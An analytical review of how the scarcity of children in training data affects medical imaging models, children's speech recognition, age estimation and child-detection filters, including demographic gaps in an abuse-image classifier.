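When either sex supplied only a quarter of the images, the networks still did significantly worse on that sex, averaged over all the diseases, than networks trained on equal numbers of each. Networks trained on equal numbers did about as well on women as networks trained only on women, even though they had seen half as many images of women, and about as well on men as networks trained only on men. A developer can therefore add a missing group without making the model worse for everyone else, at least when the group is large enough to supply half the data.

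Children make up far less than a quarter of the public datasets. We can't infer from the experiment how large their share needs to be, because a child's chest differs from an adult's in more ways than a woman's differs from a man's, and an infant's differs even more.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with two changes. They used one X-ray per patient, so that the few patients with dozens of X-rays, including one with 184, would not dominate the model's training. They also preferred X-rays labelled with a disease, because the labels come from programs that read doctors' reports and often record an ill patient as having no disease.

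They found that the share of women in the training data affected the gap between the sexes, strongly for some diseases, but did not explain all of it. On the NIH data, networks detected pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, better in men even when trained only on images of women. On CheXpert, they detected it better in women whatever the training mix. Cropping out the lower two-fifths of each image, to test an earlier suggestion that breast tissue obscures the lungs, didn't close the gap. When networks were trained on one collection and tested on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on the NIH data. Something about that collection, such as wrong labels, seems to be responsible.

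Weng and colleagues reason that a gap with a biological cause should look similar in every dataset. By that test, the errors on infants' hearts probably have a biological cause, because the same age pattern appeared in networks trained on each of the four adult datasets. Training on more scans of infants should help reduce these errors. But adding a group to the data may not make a model equally accurate for everyone, and a developer who only balanced the dataset could miss errors that come from the labels.

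### Missed illness by age

Falsely telling an ill patient that nothing is wrong can be worse than a false alarm, because the patient may wait longer for treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often this happens in different groups. For a group g, they calculated

missed illness rate = P(model reports no disease | patient is ill and belongs to g)

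Researchers trained networks on each of three American collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. The table shows how many of the images came from people aged 20 or under, and which age group had the highest rate of missed illness.

| Collection | Images from patients aged 0–20 | Age group with most missed illness |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 2.2% | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | 0.9% | 20–40 |
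| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 6.1% | Over 80 |
| All three | 2.4% | 0–20 |

The youngest patients fared worst in two of the four cases. In CheXpert, people aged 20 or under were the rarest group but did not have the most missed illness, which is hard to explain by scarcity alone. The NIH result for people over 80 is less reliable because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had very few test images for that group. The youngest group also combines newborns with adults of 19, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether infants fared worse than teenagers.

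The main objection in Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker's *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) is that young patients are also more often healthy. Among women in CheXpert, 7% to 9% of those over 40 had no disease on their X-ray, depending on ethnicity, compared with 14% to 21% of those under 40. A network can learn that young people are more likely to be well and give them scores closer to "healthy". If the same threshold is used for everybody, the network then labels more young people as healthy, including more of those who are ill.

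An example with invented numbers shows the effect. In both age groups, the model correctly clears 90% of the healthy patients.

| | Young patients | Old patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 800 |
| Healthy | 800 | 200 |
| Ill patients whom the model clears | 60 (30%) | 160 (20%) |
| Healthy patients whom the model clears | 720 | 180 |
| Chance that a cleared patient is ill | 60 / 780 = 8% | 160 / 340 = 47% |

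The model misses a larger share of the ill patients among the young than among older people. But among patients it marks as healthy, the young are much less likely to be ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same contrast in their results. They argue that the share of ill patients missed should be equal across groups, because a child with pneumonia doesn't benefit from belonging to a mostly healthy group. I find this convincing as a standard for judging a tool, but it doesn't settle what caused the gap in missed illness.

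The remedy for the gap depends on its cause. If the cause is different rates of disease, a developer can correct the gap by reweighting the data or setting a separate threshold for each age group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to separate thresholds, partly because small groups give unreliable estimates and partly because people describe their own race or ethnicity inconsistently. Inconsistent reporting is hardly a problem for age, which hospitals record.

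Wrong labels would be harder to fix. If doctors had overlooked illness more often in young patients, the labels on both the training and the test images would contain the same mistake. A model would then score better by repeating the doctors' mistake than by spotting the illness. Bernhardt and colleagues note that the program that labelled CheXpert agreed only moderately with radiologists about which X-rays showed no disease. Experts would have to relabel the images to rule out such errors.

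Newer models also perform differently across age groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared only adults, and found that a model trained on X-rays and text missed illness at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

### General models that read children's scans

Doctors can also show a scan to a general multimodal model, which accepts pictures and text and was not built for medicine. In *New frontiers in radiologic interpretation*, Bulut, Akkan Öz and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models X-rays from 172 patients with a collapsed lung, 24 of whom were aged 12 or under. They showed each model every X-ray three times, with a note that the patient had chest pain or was short of breath.

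| Correct answers | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three times, patients over 12 | 69.6% | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| All three times, patients 12 and under | 20.8% | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| At least twice, patients over 12 | 87.8% | 64.9% | 78.4% |
| At least twice, patients 12 and under | 41.7% | 50.0% | 75.0% |

All three models were much less consistent on the younger patients. But if a doctor went by the majority of the three answers, Claude 3.5 did almost as well on children as on older patients. With only 24 children in the sample, each child accounts for about four percentage points, so the exact figures are unreliable.

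A more serious weakness is that every patient in the test had a collapsed lung, so a model that always answered "collapsed lung" would have scored 100%. The test also can't measure how often the models would raise a false alarm in a healthy child. The models also date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them.

Bulut and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower scores on children, including flexible ribs, low-contrast images and a shortage of children's cases in the training data. Outsiders can't separate these causes because the companies haven't published how many children's scans their models learned from. Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, found that a specialist network was better than general models at finding fractures in children's wrists. This shows the value of training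 on the right task and patients, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having too few children, because the general models had no special training on wrists of any age.

### Few approved devices are labelled for children

The shortage extends to the tools hospitals can buy. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the 952 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by November 2024. Only 42 (4.4%) had a label naming specific ages under 18. Another 102 had a general label such as "all ages", and the labels of 565 did not mention age. Five devices were exclusively for children, and the first of these reached the market in 2020, 25 years after the first AI device.

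Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a much higher figure of 17%, or 149 of 876 devices. Adding Zapotoczny and colleagues' "all ages" devices to the 42 gives 144, or 15%, so the difference is mostly due to whether devices with a general label are counted.

A label is weak evidence that a device was tested on children. Of the 149 devices that Brewster and colleagues counted, 28 had public documents stating that the test data included children. Another 22 were tested only on adults, and the documents for the other 99 didn't make clear whether the test data included children. The FDA does not require manufacturers to state whether they tested a device on children. Some of the 99 may have been tested well, but a doctor choosing a tool for a two-year-old has no easy way to find out.

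These figures may reflect a shortage of data, but companies may also see children as a small market, and the rules for research on children are stricter than for adults. Seven companies first sold a device for adults, or without a stated age, and later applied to add children to the label, so the gap can narrow after a product is on sale.

### How much a hospital can recover

The easiest way to adapt an adult tool for children is to change its thresholds. *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (2024) used more than 7,000 children's chest X-rays to find the best thresholds, which were 15% for nodules, 11% for a collapsed lung and 6% for fluid around the lungs. Lowering the threshold for a collapsed lung to 3% helped the tool detect more cases in children under two.

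Changing the threshold leaves the network unchanged, so it works only if the network already gives ill children higher scores than healthy children of the same age. The AUC of 0.94 in Agarwal, Rau and colleagues' test suggests that this is true for many conditions in children over two. We don't know whether it is true for infants' hearts, because Erdman and colleagues tested no infants with enlarged hearts. A higher threshold would certainly reduce the false alarms in infants, but it might also make the networks miss most of the real cases.

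Fine-tuning on children's scans could correct the network's standard for a normal heart. Recognition models pretrained without images of people learned to find people after fine-tuning, which is some reason for optimism. Larrazabal and colleagues' networks were also first trained on everyday photographs, then learned to read X-rays from 48,568 examples. Few hospitals have nearly that many X-rays from children. Zapotoczny and colleagues mention a project that assembled a little over 20,000 newborn chest X-rays taken over 16 years.

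None of these studies fine-tuned an adult model on a small set of children's scans, so they don't show how much of the lost performance a hospital with a few hundred scans would recover. Researchers could find out by fine-tuning Erdman and colleagues' four networks on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 children's X-rays, then testing them on healthy and ill children of each age. They would also need to check that the networks still worked on adults.

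A review by Amit Gupta and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* (2026), recommends shared registries and federated learning, in which hospitals train one model together without sending each other their scans. Federated learning would help protect privacy and make up for the small number of children's scans at each hospital, though each hospital would still need permission to use its patients' scans.

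### When a filter on an image generator would affect medicine

Medical researchers want more children's scans but lack them because of consent, privacy and small numbers, not abuse prevention. Removing children from an image generator's training data does not remove them from hospital datasets, so such filtering did not cause the errors on infants' hearts. The medical results show that leaving out a group can harm a model's performance, but they are not evidence that child filters have already done harm.

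A general model that both reads and draws pictures could have both problems. GPT-4o is such a model, since Bulut and colleagues tested it on X-rays and OpenAI built an image generator into it. OpenAI lets it draw children, so it isn't a case of this harm. But if a developer removed children from all of such a model's training data, the filter could remove medical images too. A face detector would probably leave a chest X-ray in the data, but a filter that searches captions would remove one captioned "chest X-ray of a three-month-old infant with pneumonia", and captions in medical journals often give the patient's age.

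The developer could avoid most of this loss by exempting scans from the filter, because an X-ray of an infant's lungs is little help in making abuse images. Photographs are harder to exempt, because a doctor may need a model to recognise a rash on a child's body, but a developer has the strongest reasons to leave out pictures of undressed children, including clinical ones. It seems better to use these photographs to train a separate model for hospitals, with controlled access.

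Developers who combine datasets to train a general medical model can also lose track of children without filtering anything. Erdman and colleagues found 16 datasets that reused images from other public datasets. Eight drew on sources that listed patients' ages, and all eight left the ages out. The developers of MedSAM, a general model for outlining organs and other structures, combined 26 datasets totaling almost 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines. Erdman and colleagues estimate that 14 of the 8,508 patients were children. Without ages, a developer can't give children's scans more weight, test the model on them separately or notice that a filter has removed them.

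If filtering did remove children's scans from a general model's training data, a hospital with access to the model's weights could fine-tune it on its own scans of children. Chest X-rays of healthy infants would teach the model very little about drawing a child's face or body, so the hospital could restore the model's ability to read children's scans without undoing much of the filter's effect.

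## Speech recognition for children trained on adult voices

Children are also scarce in the recordings that developers use to train speech recognition models, which turn speech into text. As with medical scans, nobody set out to exclude children. The shortage matters most in education, where a teacher can hear only one pupil read at a time. A program that scores reading aloud could give the others far more practice.

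### How children's speech differs, and why so little of it is in the data

Children have higher voices and shorter vocal tracts than adults, and the shorter tract changes the resonances that distinguish vowels. *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* (automatic speech recognition), by Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025), adds that a child's pronunciation is inconsistent and can change over a short time. Children also hesitate, repeat themselves and leave sentences unfinished. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* gives typical pronunciations such as "tup" for "cup", "nana" for "banana" and "pasketti" for "spaghetti".

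OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used open speech model, on about 680,000 hours of audio, probably mostly of adults. DrivenData, which runs data science competitions, assembled one of the largest labelled collections of children's speech for a contest in 2026. It contained about 515 hours, less than a thousandth of the amount used to train Whisper.

Privacy law is one reason for the shortage. In the United States, an online service generally needs a parent's consent to collect a recording of a child under 13. Ahadzi and colleagues note that American and European rules also require organisations to delete children's data once it has served its purpose, so a developer can't simply keep old recordings for the next model. Consent to one use may not cover another. For *PEDBench*, Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) recorded 199 children and had permission to test commercial models on the recordings,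 but not to publish them.

### Counting the wrong words

Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the model replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the speaker said. In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Speights and Pathak imagine a child saying "My chest hurts" and a computer writing "My test works". The computer replaced two of the three words, so the word error rate is 67%.

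The word error rate can exceed 100% because a model can add words. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* (Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz) describes a recording from DrivenData's contest in which a child said "firetruck" and a model wrote "why do not you wear". The model replaced one word and added four, making five errors for one spoken word, a rate of 500%.

### Error rates by age

In June 2025, DrivenData found error rates of 40% to 76% for leading open models on children under six, compared with 6% to 7% for leading models on adults. This comparison overstates the effect of age because the adult figures come from different recordings. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) gives a fairer comparison, in which Whisper transcribed adults and children in the same preschool recordings. Its error rate was 12% for the adults and 18% for children aged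 3 to 5. In recordings from American homes, the rate was 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, with younger children at the higher end.

After the contest, DrivenData trained two models on children's speech. One transcribes the words a child meant to say, and the other transcribes the sounds the child made. The table shows their error rates on recordings not used in their training, alongside those of PhoneticXeus, a leading open model for transcribing sounds.

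| Age | Wrong words, DrivenData's model | Wrong sounds, DrivenData's model | Wrong sounds, PhoneticXeus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% | 36% | 66% |
| 5–7 | 11% | 32% | 52% |
| 8–11 | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| 12 and over | 5% | 16% | 42% |

The word model is nearly as accurate for five-year-olds as for ten-year-olds, but it still gets almost a third of the words wrong for three- and four-year-olds. The figures for the oldest group come from unusual recordings of individual speech sounds, so the 5% doesn't show that the model transcribes teenagers' conversations as well as other models transcribe adults' conversations.

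*Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen, 2025) tried to separate the causes of errors, since pronunciation and vocabulary both change with a child's age. It estimated that age and the number of words in a recording affected errors most, followed by background noise and pronunciation. A short recording gives a model little context for guessing an unclear word.

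### What fine-tuning recovers

Fine-tuning on recordings of children can remove a large share of the errors. *KIRA* (Dong, Mekkoth and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing models on MyST, a collection of recordings of American children in grades 3 to 5 talking to a virtual science tutor, and fine-tuned the most accurate ones. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on MyST and, separately, on ENNI, in which children aged 7 to 12 tell stories from pictures.

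| Model | Tested on | Before | After | Children's recordings used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet (Dong and colleagues) | MyST | 13.9% | 8.8% | About 17,600 clips |
| Whisper-small (Goodarzi and colleagues) | MyST | 22.2% | 14.6% | 168 hours |
| Whisper-small (Goodarzi and colleagues) | ENNI | 19.8% | 8.8% | 9.5 hours |

The last row is encouraging, because training on 9.5 hours of speech from 116 children more than halved the errors. But training on children telling those stories hardly helped the model transcribe children discussing science. Its error rate on MyST fell only from 22.2% to 21.7%.

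Fine-tuning a model on one collection can make it worse on another. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on MyST, then tested it on children from kindergarten to grade 10 reading aloud. The error rate fell from 85% to 63% for kindergartners but rose in every other grade, including from 22% to 54% in grade 8. A school would therefore need to test a model on its own pupils and tasks rather than rely on a published score.

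Published scores on the same collection aren't always comparable either. Attia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Kid-Whisper*, report a word error rate of 13.9% for Whisper-small on MyST before fine-tuning, while Goodarzi and colleagues report 22.2%. Differences in how researchers clean the data probably explain much of the gap. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (2025), for instance, discards MyST recordings on which a version of Whisper got more than half the words wrong. This removes bad transcripts, but also recordings of some of the children whose speech is hardest for models to transcribe.

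Fine-tuning on children's speech may help newer models less. In *CHILDES-Aligned* (2026), fine-tuning on 283 hours of it cut Whisper's errors by 19.5% on average across four tests, but cut those of two newer models, Parakeet and Canary, by only 3.6% and 5.6%. Noise remains a serious problem. The winner of DrivenData's contest had an error rate of 19% on one general test set and 48% on noisy classroom recordings.

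Less evidence exists on whether fine-tuning on children's speech makes recognition worse for adults. The Learning Agency's *How Speech Recognition Systems Struggle With Children's Voices* reproduces results from 2023 in which this fine-tuning lowered Whisper's error rate on adults reading aloud from 5% to 4%. Clear reading is an easy test, so the model could still have become less accurate on ordinary conversation. A developer worried about this could keep the original model for adults and use the fine-tuned one only for children.

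### Second-language speakers and children with speech disorders

The same 2023 results include children speaking English as a second language. Before fine-tuning, Whisper's error rate was 30% for Swedish children, 35% for Italian children and 78% for German children. Fine-tuning lowered these rates to 7%, 4% and 31%. The language a child speaks at home can't fully explain the errors, because the rate for native British children in the same collection was 74% before fine-tuning and 3% after. *Exploring Native and Non-Native English Child Speech Recognition With Whisper* (2024) reports large gains for non-native speakers from fine-tuning on only a 10% sample of each collection.

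Error rates are much higher for many children with speech disorders. *Finding My Voice* (2025) reports that a version of Whisper got 84% of words wrong in recordings of children with speech sound disorders, though some of the errors occurred because the children were recorded saying lists of words instead of sentences. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found that error rates rose with the severity of a child's autism symptoms, but were similar for children above and below the age of eight whose symptoms were equally severe. More recordings of typical speech from their own age group may not be enough for such children.

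### When a recognition error looks like the child's mistake

Reading-tutor software compares the model's transcript with the text on the page and marks the differences as mistakes. If a child reads "chest" correctly but the model transcribes it as "test", the software may mark the word wrong. A speech-therapy screening tool can make the same error with single sounds.

Shi and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their test used 334 recordings, mostly of single words, from Spanish-English bilingual children aged 3 to 7. Every recording contained a pronunciation error, and two trained annotators had agreed on each sound. For comparison, three adults recorded words with scripted errors. The table shows the share of correctly pronounced sounds that each model marked as wrong.

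| Model | Children | Adult actors |
|---|---|---|
| Azure (Microsoft's pronunciation tool) | 29% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 6% |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 41% | 7% |
| BabAR (trained only on children's speech) | 29% | 71% |

BabAR's results reverse the usual problem, since a model trained without adult speech failed badly on adults. The adults were actors, though, and they differed from the children in more than age. They were native speakers trained in phonetics, and their recordings were more controlled.

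Suppose a child says 100 sounds and mispronounces 10. Azure missed 14% of real errors in the test, so it would flag about 9 of the 10. It would also flag about 26 of the 90 correct sounds, so roughly three in four of its corrections would be wrong.

A model can also hide a child's pronunciation mistake by correcting it. If a child says "pasketti" and the model writes "spaghetti", the word error rate is zero, but the transcript omits the mispronunciation that a speech therapist needs to know about. A low word error rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is suitable for speech screening. DrivenData built separate models for words and sounds for this reason.

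Flasterstein and colleagues argue that even a transcript with 20% or 30% errors can be useful, especially in reading tests, where the program has the text in advance. This is reasonable when a teacher wants a rough record to check, but less convincing when the program corrects the child directly. Shi and colleagues also found that giving models the expected pronunciation did not consistently make them more accurate.

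Developers can make a tool more cautious. KIRA, Dong and colleagues' reading screener, rejects unusable recordings and doesn't score a word if the model detects some of its expected sounds but fewer than 60%. If the model detects none, KIRA records the word as skipped, so a very quiet reader could still lose marks. Dong and colleagues have tested the models but have not yet tested the whole screener in a classroom.

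Limiting the task may also reduce false alarms. *Phoneme-Level Mispronunciation Screening in Polish-Speaking Children with an Explainable Assistant* (Dudek, Hemmerling and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that checks only for substitutions of sounds such as "s" and "sh". In a test with only ten children, it wrongly flagged 2.7% of correct items but missed almost 39% of the errors.

### Effects in classrooms

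Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) describes a study of LitLab, a program that scores young children's reading aloud. The study, which Accelerate funded, included 410 pupils from kindergarten to second grade in Arkansas. After just under 14 weeks, pupils whose teachers used LitLab scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on the state literacy test than similar pupils in other classes, a difference equivalent to two to three months of reading growth.

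The size of the gain is doubtful. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, the teachers had volunteered, and the only measure of pupils' starting level was a label of "ready" or "at risk". The researchers had originally planned to use scores on specific reading skills as the outcome, but those scores showed no statistically significant gain.

LitLab's scores differed from the average of two human raters' scores by 6.7%, while the raters differed from each other by 3.1%. Accelerate warns that a low score might reflect a soft voice or a noisy room, and advises schools not to use the scores to identify weak readers. The study didn't measure whether wrong corrections discouraged children or slowed their learning. It found no clear difference for English learners or pupils in special education, but could have detected only a large difference.

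In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* (2026), Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford, says the main finding on AI tutors so far is that few pupils use them much. The head of Amira, which makes a popular reading tutor, replies that independent studies of the tutor have consistently found benefits.

### Collecting voices with consent, or replacing them

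Parents have reasons not to let a company record their children's voices. A recording can identify a child and may also reveal a disability. Parents in New Mexico objected to Amira because they didn't know how long it kept recordings or what it did with them. Amira says it doesn't use them commercially. The state let districts choose another test, and the Las Cruces district turned off recording and dropped the tutoring program.

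One proposal is to share models but keep the recordings private. DrivenData trained its final models partly on audio too sensitive to give to contestants, then released the models but not that audio. Shi and colleagues plan to keep their recordings of children private and use them to test other people's models. *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization in Single and Multi-Speaker Speech via Domain-Adapted SSL Models* (2026) proposes disguising children's voices instead.

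A developer could also train on recordings as they arrive and then delete them, but a model may forget what it learned from the earlier ones. Ahadzi and colleagues tested a method called elastic weight consolidation, which minimises

error on new recordings + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the model's weights, θᵢ* is its value before the new training, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much that weight mattered for the earlier recordings, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can so change unimportant weights more freely than important ones. Over ten batches of MyST recordings, ordinary fine-tuning raised the error rate from 21.4% to 22.3%, while this method lowered it to 21.1%. The benefit was small, perhaps because the batches were so alike.

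Synthetic speech is not yet a good substitute for recordings of real children. Goodarzi and colleagues cloned the voices of 80 children from one clip each, usually about four seconds long, and generated 16.6 hours of speech. Training on it lowered Whisper's error rate on ENNI from 19.8% to 16.4%, about 30% of the improvement from training on 9.5 hours of real recordings. Adding the synthetic speech to the real recordings gave no further improvement on that test. The researchers had removed "um" and other hesitations from the text, which may be one reason the synthetic speech helped less than the real recordings.

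Shi and colleagues got a similar result with synthetic adult speech containing deliberate errors. Adding it to the training data cut one model's false alarms from 8% to 3% on adult actors, but only from 26% to 22% on children. *Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) reports that making adult recordings sound childlike worked no better than using them unchanged.

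Cloning also requires recordings of some real children, whose families would have to agree to a computer imitating their voices. But a few children may be enough. With the total number of clips held fixed, Goodarzi and colleagues got an error rate of 17.4% on ENNI with five cloned voices and 17.0% with 80. The text the voices read mattered more. Cloned MyST voices reading ENNI stories lowered the error rate to 17.7%, while cloned ENNI voices reading MyST science talk raised it to 24.5%, worse than with no fine-tuning. A developer who can record only a few children might therefore do better to collect transcripts of many children's speech, with names removed, than to clone more voices.

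## Systems that must recognise children to protect them

To train an image generator without pictures of children, a developer first needs another model that can recognise children and filter them out. Age checks on websites and detectors of child abuse images must also recognise children. So must some less obvious tools that Kireev and colleagues list, such as programs that hide children's faces in security footage or detect a child left in a hot car.

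Developers can train the detector and the generator on different data, so recognising children doesn't conflict with leaving them out of the generator's training data. But somebody still has to collect and label pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues' filter relied on LLaVA, a general model that presumably learned about children from ordinary web pictures. If developers removed children from the data for general models too, later filters would have to use old models or specialised datasets.

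### Labelling children in ordinary pictures

When Kireev and colleagues looked for a dataset to test child detectors on, they found five public ones, each with between 4,800 and 188,000 pictures. All five contained only pictures with faces, and none had captions. Other researchers had used datasets made for estimating age, but some of these group people into ranges such as 10 to 19, which don't separate a child of 17 from an adult of 18.

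Pictures on the web often show a child from behind, very small in the background, or as a drawing. A detector that does well when tested on clear faces can still miss many of these pictures. The rules that platforms and courts apply to pictures of children generally don't depend on whether the face is visible.

Kireev and colleagues therefore built the hand-labelled CC3M test set that Creţu and colleagues later used. Only 5.3% of CC3M's captions contained a word such as "baby" or "girl", so labelling a random sample would have wasted most of the work. Kireev's team instead labelled only pictures in which a program had detected people, including statues, cartoons and parts of bodies. This left out pictures in which the program missed the person, so the dataset may be slightly easier than the web as a whole, because a figure that one program misses is probably hard for others to detect too.

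The two labellers judged each picture by how old the person looked and did not try to find out who it was. In many countries the legal definition of abuse material includes apparent age, which is the only age some cartoon characters have. The labellers ignored the captions, which can be wrong. After the first 1,000 pictures they compared their answers. Some disagreements came from oversights, such as missing a child in the background, and others were differences of opinion about somebody's age.

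They report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each labelled 17% of the pictures "child" at random would agree on about 72% of them. The labellers disagreed on 63 of the 10,000 pictures, so their agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) is (0.994 − 0.72) / 0.28, or about 0.98. This overstates how closely two people working alone would agree, because the 63 disagreements are those left after discussion.

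The dataset shows why detecting faces is not enough to identify pictures of children. Amazon Rekognition estimates an age range for every face it finds. When Kireev and colleagues counted a face as a child's if its range began below 18, the program caught 64.1% of the pictures with a child. Raising that limit increased the share to 84.5% at most, because the program found no face in the other 15.5%. At that setting, it also wrongly flagged 72.1% of the pictures without a child.

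With 1,675 pictures of children, the dataset is too small to train a good detector. Its labels also don't include age, sex or ethnicity, so a developer can use it to measure how many children a detector misses, but not whether it misses some groups of children more often than others.

### Errors around the age of 18

The best public tests of age estimation come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs companies' programs on photographs and compares the estimates with people's real ages. NIST found that no single program was best at everything, and that accuracy depended on picture quality and on the person's sex, age and region of birth. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that the rankings still change with demographics, resolution and the age limit.

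One of the tests imitates "Challenge 25", a rule under which a shop asks anyone who looks younger than 25 for identification, although the legal age is lower. NIST's *bynn 000*, a report card for one program, defines the main error as

FPR(x, y) = share of people aged x whom the program estimates to be at least y

where x is less than y. For an age check, a false positive is thus a young person who gets through. For a child filter the same mistake is a missed child, and a false positive is an adult whom the filter removes. Anyone choosing a detector from published figures has to check which meaning applies.

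The programs have improved quickly. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS* gives false positive rates from 4.7% to 35.3% for the first programs that NIST tested on Challenge 25, in May 2024. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that two years later the lowest rate was 1.7% and the gaps between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest programs. Some developers had made progress on those gaps earlier. Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation* describes an Idemia program from October 2024 whose accuracy varied little between men and women born in six regions of the world.

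These rates are probably too optimistic for a filter on web pictures. NIST's harder photographs include small webcam pictures taken at border crossings, often badly lit and at an angle, but even those each show one person in front of an immigration officer. A training filter also has to handle crowds, drawings and the backs of heads.

The table uses invented numbers to show whom a filter based on estimated age would remove by mistake. Suppose the age-estimation program's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four years, and the filter removes anyone estimated to be under 18. The third and fourth columns are for groups whose ages the program gets wrong by two years on average. The last column is for a stricter filter that removes anyone estimated to be under 25.

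| Real age | Removed, no bias | Removed, group judged two years too young | Removed, group judged two years too old | Removed, no bias, limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99% | Over 99% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 16 | 69% | 84% | 50% | 99% |
| 20 | 31% | 50% | 16% | 89% |
| 25 | 4% | 11% | 1% | 50% |

Nearly all the filter's mistakes involve people within a few years of age 18. It catches small children when their faces are visible, but it misses many older teenagers and removes many adults in their early twenties. This may help explain why Creţu and colleagues' filtered models drew teenagers when prompted for a child.

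An age filter biased by sex or region would shift the remaining data much as one biased by skin tone would. If it underestimated the ages of women from one region, it would remove more of them, and if it overestimated the ages of boys from that region, it would leave more of them in the data. A developer can check for this bias before filtering. For example, NIST's *cognitec 001* charts how often one program classifies 16-year-olds as older, with separate results by sex.

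Raising the limit to 25 catches nearly all the 16-year-olds, but also half the 25-year-olds and most of the 20-year-olds. Many young mothers are in that age range, so a developer who chose the stricter limit would increase the age shift in "mother" pictures even if the program had no bias.

### OpenAI's detector of abuse images

Detectors of abuse images have to work at a large scale. According to Thorn, reports to the American clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), included more than 100 million files of abuse material and related content in 2023. Investigators and platforms can find copies of known abuse images by comparing files with a list, but they need a classifier to find new ones.

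Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build a classifier for child abuse images. Some developers train on real abuse images, usually through an organisation that may lawfully hold them. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and flag a picture when both respond. The second method avoids handling illegal material, but an error in either part can cause it to miss an image. If each part catches 90% of what it should and their mistakes are unrelated, the two together catch 81%. A classifier trained on real cases can also learn signs of abuse that neither part is built to detect.

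OpenAI took the first way. On 16 November 2026, it published its *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card* (OpenAI, 2026) along with the classifier. A model card is a short document on how a developer built a model and how well it works. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this was the first one published for a classifier of this kind. ROOST makes free safety software, including a tool called Coop that works with the classifier.

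Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI trained and tested its classifier for abuse images on material from past cases. NCMEC controlled access to that material. The test included photographs and AI-generated images, and OpenAI broke down the results by estimated age, race and sex. The classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

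Missed images are what matter to a child, and by that measure the difference is larger than it may look. The classifier missed 38.7% of the images tagged as Black and between 9.7% and 15.5% of the others, a rate two and a half to four times as high. These figures are consistent with Thorn's 2024 warning that detectors might work better for light-skinned children. But they don't test skin tone directly, because, as Rodriguez and colleagues note, American racial categories don't measure physical appearance.

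The cause of the gap is unknown. The training material may contain few Black children, or the images of them may differ in quality or content. OpenAI could adapt Larrazabal and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays by training several classifiers on the same number of images, varying only the share that show Black children, and checking whether the gap closes. If it did, the remedy would be more examples; otherwise, the next step would be to examine the images and their labels.

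A developer who used such a classifier to clean training data would also cause a selection shift. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 abuse images, of which 200 show Black children, and the classifier catches 61.3% of those and 87% of the rest. It would miss about 77 images of Black children and 104 of the others. Black children's share of the remaining abuse images would rise from 20% to about 43%.

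ROOST reports that the classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children. The invented example about age estimation would suggest the opposite, since a small child is the least likely to pass for 18. Deciding whether a picture shows abuse is a different task from estimating an age, so a developer can't assume that systems for the two tasks will make errors on the same children.

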